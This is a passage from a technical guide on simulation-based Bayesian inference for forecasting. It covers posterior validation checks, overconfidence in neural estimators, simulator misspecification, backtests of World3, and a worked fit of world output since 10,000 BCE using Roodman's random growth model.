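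The economic example uses boosted decision trees, which predict the output through a long series of yes-or-no splits, instead of a Gaussian process. Lamperti, Roventini and Sani (2017), in *Agent-Based Model Calibration using Machine Learning Surrogates*, studied a growth model in which firms mine "islands" that represent technologies, search for new ones, or imitate their neighbours. They chose trees because small parameter changes can abruptly alter the behaviour of such models, whereas a Gaussian process assumes smoothness. They varied five parameters and looked for settings with growth above 2% a year and frequent extreme growth rates. Fewer than 1% of settings qualified. In each round, they ran the simulator at some of the settings that the trees predicted would qualify, then retrained the trees on the results.

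After 2,500 runs, the trees found about 80% of the qualifying settings, and a version that predicted the shape of the growth-rate distribution as a number found 90%. They were 3,750 times faster than the simulator. For a forecaster who wants every setting that fits, missing 10% to 20% could be serious, especially if the missing settings are all in one region. The trees also give no variance, so the forecaster can't tell an unexplored region from one that doesn't fit. Most of the tests used the same random numbers in every run, which hides the variation between runs. A test that averaged over random numbers took 50,000 runs, 100 at each of 500 settings.

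The last column of the table shows the fraction of each parameter's range that would remain if every range had narrowed equally. It equals the remaining fraction of the volume raised to the power 1/n, where n is the number of parameters.

| Simulator | Parameters | Runs | Waves | Volume left | Range left per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV in Uganda | 22 | 351,700 | 9 | 10⁻¹¹ | 32% |
| Covasim | 4 | 5,300 | 4 | 0.8% | 30% |
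| Particle model 1 | 19 | About 3,400 | 3 | 0.05% | 67% |
| Particle model 2 | 23 | About 5,000 | 5 | 1.5 × 10⁻¹³ | 28% |
| Island economy | 5 | 2,500 | None | Not estimated | Not estimated |

The volumes for the particle models are rough, because Iskauskas and colleagues estimated them from the smallest box that contained 800 surviving settings. The HIV and Covasim fits narrowed the typical parameter by about the same amount, even though one reduced the volume to a hundred-billionth and the other to 0.8%.

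## Checking that the computed posterior is right

A posterior can be wrong because the simulator doesn't describe the world, or because the algorithm hasn't found the posterior that the simulator and the prior imply. A modeller can test the algorithm without real data by fitting artificial records generated from known parameters. Thiele notes that reducing one problem often worsens the other, since a more accurate simulator is usually slower and leaves fewer runs for training.

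### Recovering known parameters

The first check is the recovery test described earlier as a test of identifiability. A few artificial records are enough to expose gross errors, such as two parameters in the wrong order. They are too few to show whether the intervals have the right width, because even a correct 95% interval misses the true value in one case out of 20 on average. *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) adds that Bayesian intervals generally have the right coverage only on average over the prior, not at each parameter value.

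For example, suppose a growth rate has a normal prior with a mean of 2% and a standard deviation of 1 point, and the record measures the rate with a standard error of 1 point. If the true rate is 4%, 90% intervals from the correct posterior contain it only 63% of the time, because the prior pulls them towards 2%. If the true rate is 2%, they contain it 98% of the time. Averaged over true rates drawn from the prior, the coverage is exactly 90%. A modeller who ran the test only at 4% would wrongly conclude that the method was broken.

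### Simulation-based calibration

Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, therefore draw the true values from the prior. The "calibration" in the name refers to coverage, not to fitting. The procedure is:

1. Draw a parameter value from the prior and simulate a record with it.
2. Fit the record and take, say, 999 draws from the computed posterior.
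3. Count how many of these draws are below the true value. This count is the rank, which lies between 0 and 999.
4. Repeat for several hundred records and plot a histogram of the ranks.

If the computed posteriors are exact, the histogram of ranks is flat apart from random variation. Drawing a parameter and then a record gives the same distribution of pairs as drawing a record and then a parameter from that record's exact posterior. The true value is therefore distributed like one more posterior draw, so every rank is equally likely.

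The shape of the histogram helps identify the error. With ten bins, each should contain 10% of the records. If the computed posteriors are normal but have half the correct standard deviation, the lowest and highest bins contain 26% each, which gives a U shape. Posteriors that are too wide produce a hump in the middle. If the width is right but the posteriors are half a standard deviation too high, the lowest bin contains 22% and the highest 4%, so the ranks shift in the opposite direction to the bias. Correlated draws from a Markov chain also cause spikes at both ends, so Talts and colleagues thin the chain first.

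They recommend about 20 records per bin, or 200 for ten bins. The histogram can still hide small errors. In one of their examples, a model of HIV prevalence in Kenya, the histogram of ranks from 1,000 records looked flat, but a plot of the ranks' cumulative distribution revealed a slight bias in a popular approximation.

Ranking each parameter separately can miss errors in the relationships between them. Suppose two parameters have a true posterior correlation of −0.9, but the network's posterior has none. Both rank histograms are flat, but the network's posterior for the sum of the parameters is about three times too wide. The test works for any single number calculated from the parameters, and *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (2022) shows that the choice of number determines which errors the test can detect. A forecaster should therefore also test the quantity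 to be forecast, such as long-run growth.

A failed rank test doesn't measure the size of the error. *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (Delaunoy, 2024) trained four neural methods on the same 10,000 runs of a falling-feather simulator and applied the rank test to the product of the simulator's two parameters, gravity and drag. With 1,000 test records, the ranks were uneven enough to reject three of the methods at the 1% level, including neural posterior estimation (NPE), but not neural ratio estimation (NRE). Yet NPE gave the true parameters a higher average log density than NRE did (1.55 compared with 0.90), so its posteriors were closer to the exact ones on average. The rank test is therefore useful for finding faults, but the average log density on unused runs is a better basis for choosing between methods.

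### Expected coverage

Expected coverage is the share of simulated records for which the computed region contains the true parameters, which are drawn from the prior. The region is usually the highest-density region, the smallest one that holds, say, 90% of the posterior probability. Because this region covers all the parameters at once, the check can reveal wrong correlations between them, but Deistler and colleagues point out that it doesn't identify which parameter is at fault.

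Suppose 90% intervals contain the truth in 78 of 100 simulated cases. If the true coverage were 90%, the standard error of this percentage would be

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 100) = 0.03,

or 3 points. The result is 12 points too low, which is four standard errors. Correct intervals would do this badly about once in 3,000 tests, so the modeller should conclude that the posterior is overconfident. The actual coverage is probably between 69% and 85%. If the posteriors are roughly normal and correctly centred, 78% coverage means that the intervals should be about a third wider.

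A result of 86 out of 100 would be inconclusive, because it is only 1.3 standard errors too low. Reliably detecting a shortfall of 3 percentage points takes about 900 cases, which give a standard error of 1 point.

Highest-density regions can have perfect coverage even when the posterior is biased. In *Sampling-Based Accuracy Testing of Posterior Estimators for General Inference*, Lemos, Coogan and colleagues (2023) constructed such a case and developed TARP (tests of accuracy with random points), which detects it. For each simulated record, the program picks a random reference point in parameter space and calculates the share of posterior draws that are closer to it than the true parameters are. With exact posteriors, this share is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The test needs only draws, not densities, so it suits diffusion models. Lemos and colleagues applied it to a problem with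 256 parameters.

They also prove that a posterior with the correct coverage for every possible choice of reference points must be exact. A real test uses only some of these choices and a limited number of records, so passing it is good evidence but not proof.

### Classifier tests and a second method

A classifier can detect errors that the modeller did not anticipate. It receives simulated records, half paired with their true parameters and half with a draw from the computed posterior, and learns to tell the two kinds of pair apart. If the posteriors are exact, no classifier can be right more than half the time on new pairs. The modeller retrains the classifier several times with shuffled labels to find out how far its accuracy could exceed half by chance. A weak classifier may miss real errors, and high accuracy doesn't show whether the posterior is too narrow or too wide.

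The modeller can also fit the real record with a second method. ABC and NPE tend to fail in different ways, so comparing their posteriors can reveal errors. If the posteriors differ greatly, at least one is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence, especially if both methods use the same summary statistics or the same stored runs. Agreement with an exact method is more convincing, and this can be tested on a simplified version of the simulator whose likelihood can be computed. Zhang and colleagues compared their networks' posteriors with likelihood-based ones where these were available. They used rank histograms for a version of Franke and Westerhoff's stock market model because it had no likelihood-based posterior to compare against.

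### The evidence on overconfidence

The best-known study of coverage is *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?* (Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues, 2021). It tested NPE and NRE, the sequential versions of NPE, NRE and neural likelihood estimation, and rejection and sequential ABC. The seven test problems included an epidemic on a grid, a queue, predators and prey, and colliding black holes. The methods used between 1,024 and 131,072 simulator runs, although some combinations took too much computation to test.

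Every method was overconfident on at least one problem. Overconfidence was worse with few runs, particularly for the sequential methods, which are designed to save runs. Hermans and colleagues suggest this may be because, as described earlier, later rounds can fail to recover from a bad early one. More runs usually helped but did not guarantee adequate coverage.

A large tolerance normally widens the ABC posterior, but it can also shift it away from the truth. That shift may help explain the ABC results, as may the few hundred accepted draws, which give only a rough outline of the region. The results also come from the simplest form of ABC, which compares raw data without regression adjustment, so a careful application could do better.

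Hermans and colleagues had to repeat the whole fit for 300 records, with new simulator runs each time, to measure the coverage of a sequential method. The result still describes the training procedure in general, not the one network fitted to the real data. Dyer and colleagues consider rank tests infeasible for large agent-based models fitted with kernel density estimation, because these tests also require repeated fits with new simulator runs.

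The simplest remedy is an ensemble, which averages the posteriors of several networks trained from different random starting points. Ensembles of five consistently had higher coverage than single networks, but some were still overconfident. Averaging also makes the posterior less precise. If five posteriors each have a standard deviation of 1 and their means have a standard deviation of 0.75, the average posterior is 25% wider than each of them. An ensemble needs no extra simulator runs, but it can't remove an error that all its members share.

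Balanced training, which Delaunoy and others introduced in 2022, changes the training itself. In NRE, it penalises the classifier unless its estimates d of the probability that a pair is genuine satisfy

average d on genuine pairs + average d on shuffled pairs = 1.

The ideal classifier meets this condition, but so does one that always outputs 0.5, which would return the prior as the posterior. The penalty therefore tends to make wrong posteriors too wide rather than too narrow. According to Delaunoy, balanced methods often produce posteriors that have roughly correct coverage or are too wide. With few simulator runs, these posteriors can lose much of the information in the data.

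A newer approach replaces the single network with a Bayesian neural network, which averages over many networks compatible with the training runs. In Delaunoy's tests, its coverage was adequate or only slightly too low even with about ten runs. But the most cautious version could need orders of magnitude more runs than ordinary NPE to be as precise. A less cautious version did better on a cosmological problem, where a few hundred runs gave good coverage and more accurate posteriors than a single network.

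These remedies have not solved the problem. In 2026, Thiele still warned that posteriors trained on a limited number of runs can easily be quite wrong. The 2021 study predates the use of diffusion models, truncated sequential methods and TabPFN for this purpose, so it doesn't show whether they are less prone to overconfidence.

Hermans and colleagues argue that a posterior that is too wide is better than one that is too narrow, since wrongly excluding a parameter value can mislead a whole line of research. That makes sense for a physicist trying to rule out theories. A forecaster has more reason to worry about excess width because it can, for example, greatly exaggerate the probability of explosive growth.

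### Correct on average, wrong for the real record

Rank tests and expected coverage average over all the records that the prior and simulator can produce, so errors on different kinds of record can cancel out. Suppose half of these records show slow growth and half show acceleration, and a network's 90% intervals contain the truth in 99% of the slow cases and 81% of the accelerating ones. The average coverage is exactly 90%, even though the posterior is wrong for both kinds of record.

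A network that ignores the data and always returns the prior also passes, because 90% of parameter values drawn from the prior lie in the prior's own 90% region. The basic version of TARP doesn't detect this either. Lemos and colleagues detected such a network by placing each reference point near the first observation in the record, so that the point depended on the data. The classifier test can also detect such a network. The simplest safeguard is to check that the posterior gives the true parameters a higher average log density than the prior does.

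Local checks examine the posterior near the real data. With an amortised network, the modeller can simulate 20,000 records, keep the 400 most like the real one, and calculate the coverage of the 90% intervals on those, with a standard error of 1.5 points. If the posterior is right, coverage should still be 90%, because the records were selected by their data. Selecting them by their true parameters would change that figure, as the growth-rate example showed.

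If too few simulated records resemble the real one, a classifier trained on all the simulated records can estimate the error in the computed posterior at the real data. Deistler and colleagues warn that such checks often need many more simulations and that a badly trained classifier can give misleading results.

Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior SBC*, adapt the rank test instead. They draw parameters from the posterior for the real data, simulate a new record from each draw, and fit the real and new records together. The ranks of the drawn parameters should again be uniform. This focuses the test on plausible parameter values, but a network trained on single records would need retraining on pairs.

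### A checklist for someone else's fit

A reader can go through these questions in order and stop relying on the stated intervals at the first serious failure.

1. Did the modellers recover known parameters from artificial records with the same length, gaps and measurement errors as the real one?
2. Did they draw the test parameters from the whole prior, and keep the test records out of training and out of the choice of settings?
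3. Are the rank histograms flat for every parameter and for the forecast itself, with at least 200 records?
4. Is the coverage correct at several levels, such as 50%, 90% and 95%, given its sampling error? If the forecast depends on rare outcomes, the 95% level matters most.
5. Does the posterior predict the true parameters of test records better than the prior does?
6. Did a joint test, such as TARP with data-dependent reference points or a classifier, look for errors in the relationships between parameters?
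7. Is the coverage also correct for simulated records that resemble the real one?
8. For a sequential fit, did the modellers repeat the entire procedure on artificial records? If they tested it on only 20, even perfect 90% intervals would give a standard error of nearly 7 points.
9. Does the forecast stay about the same with a second method, or at least with a network retrained from a different random start?

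## When the simulator is wrong

A simulator is misspecified if no parameter setting makes it behave like the real process. A posterior from a misspecified simulator can pass every check in the previous section and still be wrong about the world, because those checks all use records that the simulator itself produced. *Simulation-based Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2025) notes that simulation-based inference methods commonly assume an accurate simulator, and that this assumption is often false in realistic applications.

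### Different methods give different wrong answers

Suppose a simulator generates financial crises that occur independently, at an average rate of λ per decade. The number of crises in a decade then has a Poisson distribution, whose mean and variance both equal λ. In the real world, one crisis often sets off others. If a very long record has a mean of 1 crisis per decade and a variance of 5, no value of λ can match both.

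If the simulator were right, every method in the table would converge to the same λ. Here they give different values, so the forecasts differ too. If the real counts follow a negative binomial distribution, a common choice for events that cluster, the correct chance of a decade without a crisis is 67%.

| Method | Chosen λ | Chance of a decade without a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 1 | 37% |
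| Simulated moments, standard weights | 1 | 37% |
| ABC or simulated moments, each summary divided by its standard deviation | 2 | 14% |
| Synthetic likelihood | 2.65 | 7% |
| ABC or simulated moments, unscaled summaries | 3 | 5% |

(The weights and standard deviations come from simulations at λ = 1.) With a long record, likelihood-based fits settle on the setting with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from reality, which for this simulator is the one that matches the mean. *Simulation-based Criticism of Complex Biological Models with Neural Evidence Estimation* (2026) describes such estimates as "wrong-yet-interpretable". Simulated moments and ABC settle on the closest match under the modeller's chosen distance. With the standard weights, the variance happens not to affect the estimate, because the mean of Poisson counts is sufficient for λ. Synthetic likelihood gives a high rate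 because simulated variances scatter more when λ is large, so the mismatch is smaller relative to the scatter.

For ABC, Frazier, Robert and Rousseau (2017), in *Model Misspecification in ABC*, prove that the plain version converges to the closest match if the tolerance stays slightly above the smallest achievable distance. Regression adjustment then moves the draws away from it. If θ* is the closest setting, s* its average summaries and β the regression slope, the adjusted draws gather around

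θ* − β × (s* − s_obs),

which may fit badly or even lie outside the range of possible values.

They tested this with a simulator that draws 100 values from a normal distribution with an unknown mean and a variance of 1. The real data had a variance of 1, 2 or 3, and the summaries were the sample mean and variance. Each fit kept the 1% of 25,000 runs whose summaries were closest to those of the data. The table shows how often the 95% intervals contained the true mean in 1,000 repetitions. The figures for the exact posterior come from a direct calculation, not from the experiment.

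| Real variance | Exact posterior | Plain ABC | ABC, linear adjustment | ABC, neural-network adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 98% | 94% | 95% |
| 2 | 83% | 96% | 72% | 73% |
| 3 | 74% | 91% | 46% | 42% |

The exact posterior is too narrow because it is based on the simulator's variance of 1. Plain ABC has better coverage mainly because its intervals are wider, about 0.62 at a variance of 3 compared with 0.38 after linear adjustment, so its robustness is partly a side effect of its inefficiency.

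Neural estimators can fail less predictably. Cannon, Ward and Schmon (2022), in *Investigating the Impact of Model Misspecification in Neural Simulation-based Inference*, used almost the same example, with the sample mean and standard deviation as summaries. When they added noise with a standard deviation of 2 to the data, the observed standard deviation rose to about 2.2. In simulated records it is close to 1 and typically varies by only 0.07, so the networks had been trained on nothing similar. The posteriors from NPE and NLE did not overlap each other, and both were far from the correct posterior for the simulator. The size of the error also varied unpredictably from one trained network to another, which rules out a standard correction.

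Cannon and colleagues then ran larger tests on three models, with 50 data sets at each of five levels of misspecification. In a model of market volatility, they multiplied 16 of 100 observations by factors of 5 to 20 to imitate a sudden shock. No method gave satisfactory posteriors at every level. Even plain ABC, which performed well in the other two models, gave overconfident posteriors. Ensembles of networks helped only partly. A growth record that includes a world war could cause the same problem for a network trained on simulations of peacetime.

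### The discrepancy term

Kennedy and O'Hagan's 2001 paper on fitting computer models proposed including the simulator's error in the statistical model. In its simplest form, their formula is

observation = simulator(x, θ) + δ(x) + noise,

where x stands for the conditions, such as the date, and δ is the discrepancy, the gap that remains between the simulator and reality at the best θ. They treat δ as an unknown smooth function with a Gaussian-process prior. The model-error variance in history matching is a simpler version of the same idea.

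Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan (2014), in *Learning about physical parameters*, show why this is difficult. Their example is a machine that loses some of its output to friction. With effort x, it really produces

0.65x / (1 + x/20),

but the simulator leaves out friction and predicts θx. The true θ is 0.65, the machine's efficiency at very low effort. Suppose a modeller takes 11 measurements at efforts between 0.2 and 4, each with an error of 0.01, and ignores the discrepancy. The best fit is then θ = 0.563 with a standard error of 0.001, about 70 standard errors from the truth. More measurements would only make the modeller more certain of the wrong value.

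Adding a δ with a vague prior creates the opposite problem. Almost any θ fits, because δ can make up the difference, so the posterior for θ is wide and more data hardly narrow it. Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan found that a discrepancy term gave correct predictions within the range of the data, but they recovered the true θ only when the prior for δ contained realistic information, such as the fact that friction does not reduce the output at zero effort.

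A forecaster may not need the true θ. At an effort of 10, well outside the data, the machine produces 4.33. The simulator predicts 5.63 with the fitted θ (30% too high) and 6.5 with the true θ (50% too high). So when the simulator is wrong, using a parameter value from a careful independent study can make the forecast worse.

The discrepancy term does not solve extrapolation either. In a growth fit, x is the date. If the discrepancy δ has a correlation length of 20 years, the correlation between its values at the end of the data and 50 years later is exp(−(50/20)²), or 0.2%. The forecast then consists of the simulator's output plus the uncertainty the modeller assigned to δ in advance.

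### Detecting a wrong simulator

The test that takes the least computation is the prior predictive check described earlier, which is done before fitting. It compares the real record with runs from the whole prior, and should compare the summaries jointly as well as one at a time. Suppose two summaries have a correlation of 0.95 across the runs, and the real record is 1.5 standard deviations above average on one and 1.5 below on the other. Each value is unremarkable, but the Mahalanobis distance of the pair is 9.5, so the simulator practically never produces that combination.

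A posterior predictive check runs the simulator with draws from the posterior and compares the results with the real record. In the crisis example, a fit to the mean of 50 decades gives λ close to 1. Simulated records of that length then have variances of about 1, give or take 0.25. With an observed variance of 5, the simulator clearly fails the check. Checking the mean would have missed the problem, because the fit had already matched it. The most useful checks therefore compare features that the forecast depends on but the fit did not use. One such check is to plot the errors against time, which reveals a systematic pattern in the fit to world output in the next section.

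This check is less conclusive with a neural posterior, because the network, rather than the simulator, could have caused a failure. Schmitt, Bürkner and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks*, warn that a wrong posterior can also look legitimate. In one experiment on reaction times, NPE agreed closely with Markov chain Monte Carlo when the model was right, but differed considerably when the data included occasional slow responses from people whose minds had wandered.

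One test checks the learned summaries of a real record before computing the posterior. Training includes a penalty that pushes the summaries of simulated records towards a standard normal distribution. If a real record's summaries fall far outside that distribution, the simulator may be wrong for that record. With four summaries, for instance, 95% of simulated records should have a squared distance from the centre below 9.5, so a real record at 60 would be unlike anything in training. The test works on new data without retraining, but it could miss unusual features that the summaries leave out.

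ABC users can test the simulator with their stored runs. Frazier and colleagues suggest plotting the acceptance rate against the tolerance. With one parameter and a correct simulator, the rate should fall roughly in a straight line, but if the simulator is wrong, it drops almost to zero before the tolerance does. Their second test measures the gap between the posterior means from plain and regression-adjusted ABC. They estimated the gap to expect from a correct simulator by fitting 100 records generated by the simulator itself. In the normal example, this test detected the error in 96% of cases when the real variance was 2, and in 99% when it was 3.

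### Remedies and their assumptions

Some remedies add an error term to each summary. *Robust Neural Posterior Estimation and Statistical Model Criticism* (2022) uses a prior under which most errors are tiny but a few can be large. It infers what the summaries would have been without the errors, passes many plausible versions to an ordinary NPE network, and averages the resulting posteriors. The estimated errors also indicate which features the simulator gets wrong. *Misspecification-robust Sequential Neural Likelihood for Simulation-based Inference* (2023) detects and corrects misspecification in NLE, and *Robustifying Approximate Bayesian Computation* (2025) adapts a similar approach from synthetic likelihood to ABC.

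Error terms work best when most summaries are right, because the wrong ones then stand out. With only two summaries, as in the crisis example, the record fits both λ = 1 with an error of 4 in the variance and λ = 5 with an error of −4 in the mean. The choice between them depends largely on the prior for the errors.

Dropping a summary that the simulator can't match is simpler, but it assumes that the modeller knows which summary is at fault and that the forecast doesn't depend on the missing feature. Without the variance, every method in the crisis example would estimate λ = 1, and the forecast would still be 37% instead of 67%. *Learning Robust Statistics for Simulation-based Inference under Model Misspecification* automates the choice by penalising learned summaries that differ between the real and simulated records. As appliedAI's *Model Misspecification in Simulation-Based Inference*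 explains, this makes the network specific to one real record, and someone has to choose the penalty's weight.

Weakened updating reduces the influence of the data by raising the likelihood to a power α between 0 and 1:

posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^α.

If the posterior is roughly normal and the prior is wide, this multiplies the posterior's standard deviation by 1/√α. In the normal example with a real variance of 3, α = 1/3 would give exactly the right width. But weakening the likelihood assumes the fit is centred in the right place. For the machine with friction, the 95% interval would include the true θ only if α were below about 0.0008, and nobody could choose that value without already knowing the true θ. If there is no explicit likelihood, the modeller has to weaken an approximation to it or another measure of fit.

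Newer neural methods are meant to avoid applying the network to data unlike its training data. Kelly and Frazier (2026), in *Preconditioned Robust Neural Posterior Estimation for Misspecified Simulators*, give more weight in training to runs whose summaries are near the observed ones, then fit a robust version of NPE. This improved accuracy and coverage in two synthetic examples and one real one. The method still needs some runs reasonably close to the real record. Many robust methods lose the advantage of amortisation, according to *Minimum Distance Summaries for Robust Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026), because they use the observed data in training or add a separate error model. *Amortised and provably-robust simulation-based inference* (2026) aims to provide robustness while keeping amortisation.

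The method in *Addressing Misspecification in Simulation-based Inference through Data-driven Calibration* uses a small set of real cases with measured parameters to learn how real data differ from simulated data. An engineer might have such a set from expensive laboratory tests, but a forecaster of world output has none, because nobody has measured the true parameters of a world economy.

It is hard to say which robust method is best, partly because, as appliedAI notes, the field has no standard set of test problems. None of these methods can supply a mechanism that the simulator lacks. In the crisis example, a simulator in which each crisis raises the probability of another would need only one more parameter to match both the mean and the variance, and its forecast could be close to 67%.

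### Backtesting and the limits of one regime

A forecaster can also test the simulator and the fitting method together by fitting the simulator to data up to some date and scoring its forecasts for later years. The fit should use only figures available at that date, and the forecaster should compare the forecasts with a simple benchmark such as constant growth. The forecaster also has to repeat every choice that depended on the data, including the choice of summaries, using only those figures. Some hindsight is unavoidable, because a simulator written in 2026 reflects its designer's knowledge of the 2008 financial crisis.

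Long forecast horizons leave few independent tests. Annual data from 1950 to 2025 allow only two non-overlapping 20-year forecasts if each fit uses at least 35 years of data. Starting a forecast every year would produce many more scores, but they would mostly measure the same events.

A simulator that forecasts well within one period may not do so in the next. Angus Maddison's *The World Economy* (2001) puts world growth at 4.9% a year from 1950 to 1973 and 3.0% over the following 25 years. A steady-growth model could easily have passed a backtest within the first period. Extrapolating its 4.9% growth from 1973 would have overestimated output in 1998 by 58%.

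The best-documented long backtest of a world simulator, World3, has the same weakness. World3 models population, industry, food, resources and pollution, and its creators used it for *The Limits to Growth* (1972). In its "standard run", growth continues into the twenty-first century and then collapses. *A comparison of The Limits to Growth with 30 years of reality* (Turner, 2008) compared the published scenarios with data for 1970 to 2000. The data matched the standard run well, but not the scenarios with comprehensive technology or stabilising policies. Almost all of the data came from after the scenarios were published, so this was a real test.

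*Update to limits to growth* (Herrington, 2021) compared four scenarios with newer data and found that the standard run was no longer among the two closest. Of the two that were, one assumes more resources and ends in a collapse caused by pollution, while the other assumes rapid technological progress and ends in a milder decline. The differences in fit were often small, and the four scenarios diverge much more after 2020. About half a century of data had therefore not settled whether the model forecasts a collapse.

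In *Recalibration of limits to growth*, Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2023) adjusted the parameters of the 2005 version of World3 to match the historical record more closely. The largest relative changes were to the lifetime of industrial capital, the delay before pollution takes effect, and the time needed to develop urban and industrial land. In the recalibrated model, most variables peaked higher and a few years later, but the model still produced overshoot and collapse.

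That result is weak evidence for a collapse, because the data come from the period of growth. In the original World3, obtaining resources takes 5% of industrial capital while at least 60% of the initial stock remains, and 50% once the stock is down to 30%. Until the stock falls below 60%, the assumption about how much capital scarcer resources require doesn't affect the simulated history, so neither a fit nor a backtest in that period can test that assumption.

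## Worked case: world output since 10,000 BCE

Economists have estimated gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, back to prehistory. By these estimates, output doubled between 2000 and 2019, while the earliest doublings probably took thousands of years. The most careful statistical fit to this record uses a model with a likelihood formula, so it doesn't need simulation-based inference. The case is still useful because more realistic versions of the model have no likelihood formula, and because the model's forecast of infinite output by about 2047 rests on assumptions that a single data series can hardly test.

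### A growth law that reaches infinity

The simplest law for accelerating growth is

dy/dt = s × y^(1+B),

where y is output and s and B are constants. The growth rate is therefore g = s × y^B. If B is zero, growth is constant. If B is 1, the growth rate doubles whenever output doubles. For any B above zero, each doubling takes less time than the one before by a fixed proportion, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. The solution is

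y(t) = [sB × (T − t)]^(−1/B),

which becomes infinite at date T. An economy growing at rate g has 1/(B × g) years left until then. With B = 0.5 and growth of 2%, that is 100 years.

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, fitted this curve to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. The typical error was only 7%, B was about 1, and T was late 2026, plus or minus 5.5 years. The date in their full title was Friday, 13 November 2026. The biologist Joel Cohen explains in Gibbs (2026), *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the exact day was von Foerster's birthday and a joke. The date has passed, and a little over 8 billion people are alive.

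The formula correctly gives 5.5 billion people for 1993, but for 2019 it gives 23 billion instead of 7.6 billion. The error was visible much earlier in growth rates. In 1993 the formula required population growth of 2.9%, but the actual rate was 1.5%, down from a peak of 2.1% in 1968. The population level still matched in 1993 only because population had grown faster than the formula implied in the 1960s and risen above its curve. A backtest that scored population levels would therefore have passed the formula in 1993, 25 years after the growth rate peaked.

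Two similar curves for output become infinite at earlier dates, which have already passed. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) fits world output from 1 to 1973 CE with a curve that becomes infinite in 2005. The best such curve in Hanson (1998), *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, becomes infinite in 2004. In *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, Johansen and Sornette estimated a later date for both population and output, 2052, give or take ten years.

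### A random version with an exact likelihood

These fits treat departures from the curve as errors around a fixed path. But a plague or an early invention changes everything that follows, so its effects should carry forward. David Roodman, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, built this into a random growth model. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, uses the equation

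dY = (sY^(1+B) + δY) dt + σ √(Y × Y^(1+B)) dW.

The first bracket is the old law plus a depreciation term, with δ usually negative. dW is a random shock over a tiny step of time, and σ sets its size.

The equation looks intractable, but a change of variable simplifies it. Let X = Y^(−B). Without shocks or depreciation, X falls in a straight line, by sB a year, and reaches zero at the moment output becomes infinite. With them, it follows

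dX = (bX + c) dt + √(2aX) dW,

where a, b and c are combinations of the original parameters. This is a process that William Feller studied in 1951 and that finance later adopted for interest rates. Its transition density, the kind of formula that turns a likelihood into a simple product, is known for intervals of any length, so ordinary maximum likelihood finds the parameters. Uneven spacing is no problem, which matters for a record whose first two dates are 5,000 years apart and whose last two are nine years apart.

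The change of variable works only if the same B governs both growth and the size of the shocks. Roodman acknowledges that this assumption may misstate how random history has been.

### How anyone knows the output of 5000 BCE

Roodman's preferred series has 36 dates from 10,000 BCE to 2019, 24 of them before 1820. Its population figures before 1500 come from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. Compilers of such series drew on ancient censuses and on studies of how many people a given kind of farming could support, and they often copied or adjusted each other's figures. The published series rarely differ by more than 30%, but this agreement is weak evidence of accuracy because the estimates are not independent.

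The figures for income per person are even less certain. For 10,000 BCE, Roodman assumed $400 a year in 1990 dollars, which was Angus Maddison's figure for bare subsistence. Maddison also supplied estimates for the years 1, 1000, 1500 and later dates. Between these dates, Roodman made income rise and fall with population. Output is population times income, so most of the ancient output figures are really population figures in different units. Tying income to population also makes average world income fall slightly between 1300 and 1400, although historians think the Black Death raised incomes in Europe.

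To reflect the uncertainty, Roodman borrowed error ranges from a database of historical land use. They run from ±100% for 10,000 BCE through ±75% for 1 CE and ±25% for 1700 to ±1% for 2000. If h is the range as a fraction, each observation gets the weight

1 / (1 + 2h²),

so the oldest figures count a third as much as modern ones. This is a rough substitute for an observation model, because it ignores the link between errors in neighbouring growth rates.

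### Four samples, four dates

Roodman fitted the model with and without the three earliest figures (for 1 million, 300,000 and 25,000 BCE), and with either annual or ten-yearly data after 1950.

| Record starts | Data after 1950 | B | Standard error | Median year of explosion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million BCE | Annual | 0.52 | 0.03 | 2060 |
| 1 million BCE | Every ten years | 0.63 | 0.04 | 2041 |
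| 10,000 BCE | Annual | 0.43 | 0.04 | 2073 |
| 10,000 BCE | Every ten years | 0.55 | 0.05 | 2047 |

Roodman mildly prefers the last version. Starting in 10,000 BCE avoids the period before language, when innovations probably spread no faster than the descendants of the people who made them. Data at ten-year intervals leave out short booms and recoveries, which the model does not represent. With B = 0.55, the growth rate doubles each time output rises by a factor of 3.5. The 95% range for the median explosion date is 2031 to 2063, and the fitted probability that output never explodes is about one in 10⁶⁹.

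That last number holds only if the equation is correct, and the table gives reasons to doubt that it is. The annual data contain all the ten-yearly figures, so a correct model should give nearly the same B with either. Instead, B changes by 0.11 or 0.12, more than two standard errors. The estimated chance that an economy of the original size never takes off varies even more, from 98% in the first version to one in six billion in the last.

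Roodman also ran a recovery test of the kind recommended earlier. Starting from the preferred estimates, Roodman simulated at least 1,000 histories in steps of a tenth of a year, sampled each at 36 dates, and fitted B again. Maximum likelihood estimates had a standard deviation of 0.05 and almost no bias. Least squares on growth rates, which the economist Michael Kremer used in a 1993 study, gave a standard deviation of 0.136 and a small upward bias. So if history follows the equation, 36 dates are enough to estimate B well. However, the simulated records had no measurement error, and Roodman discarded histories in which output ended lower than it began.

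### The misses follow a pattern

If the model is right, each observation should fall at a random percentile of the distribution predicted from the previous observation. Roodman found no significant problem with the percentiles' overall spread, but consecutive percentiles are clearly related (p = 0.007). The percentiles rise through 1820, 1870 and 1913, and from 1960 they fall at every observation.

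The second pattern is easier to see in growth rates. The predictions below use the preferred estimates, start each period from actual output, and assume no new shocks. They leave out depreciation because it is negligible at this scale.

| Period | Predicted growth per year | Actual growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1950–1960 | 1.6% | 4.7% |
| 1960–1970 | 2.1% | 5.0% |
| 1970–1980 | 2.7% | 3.8% |
| 1980–1990 | 3.5% | 3.1% |
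| 1990–2000 | 4.2% | 3.1% |
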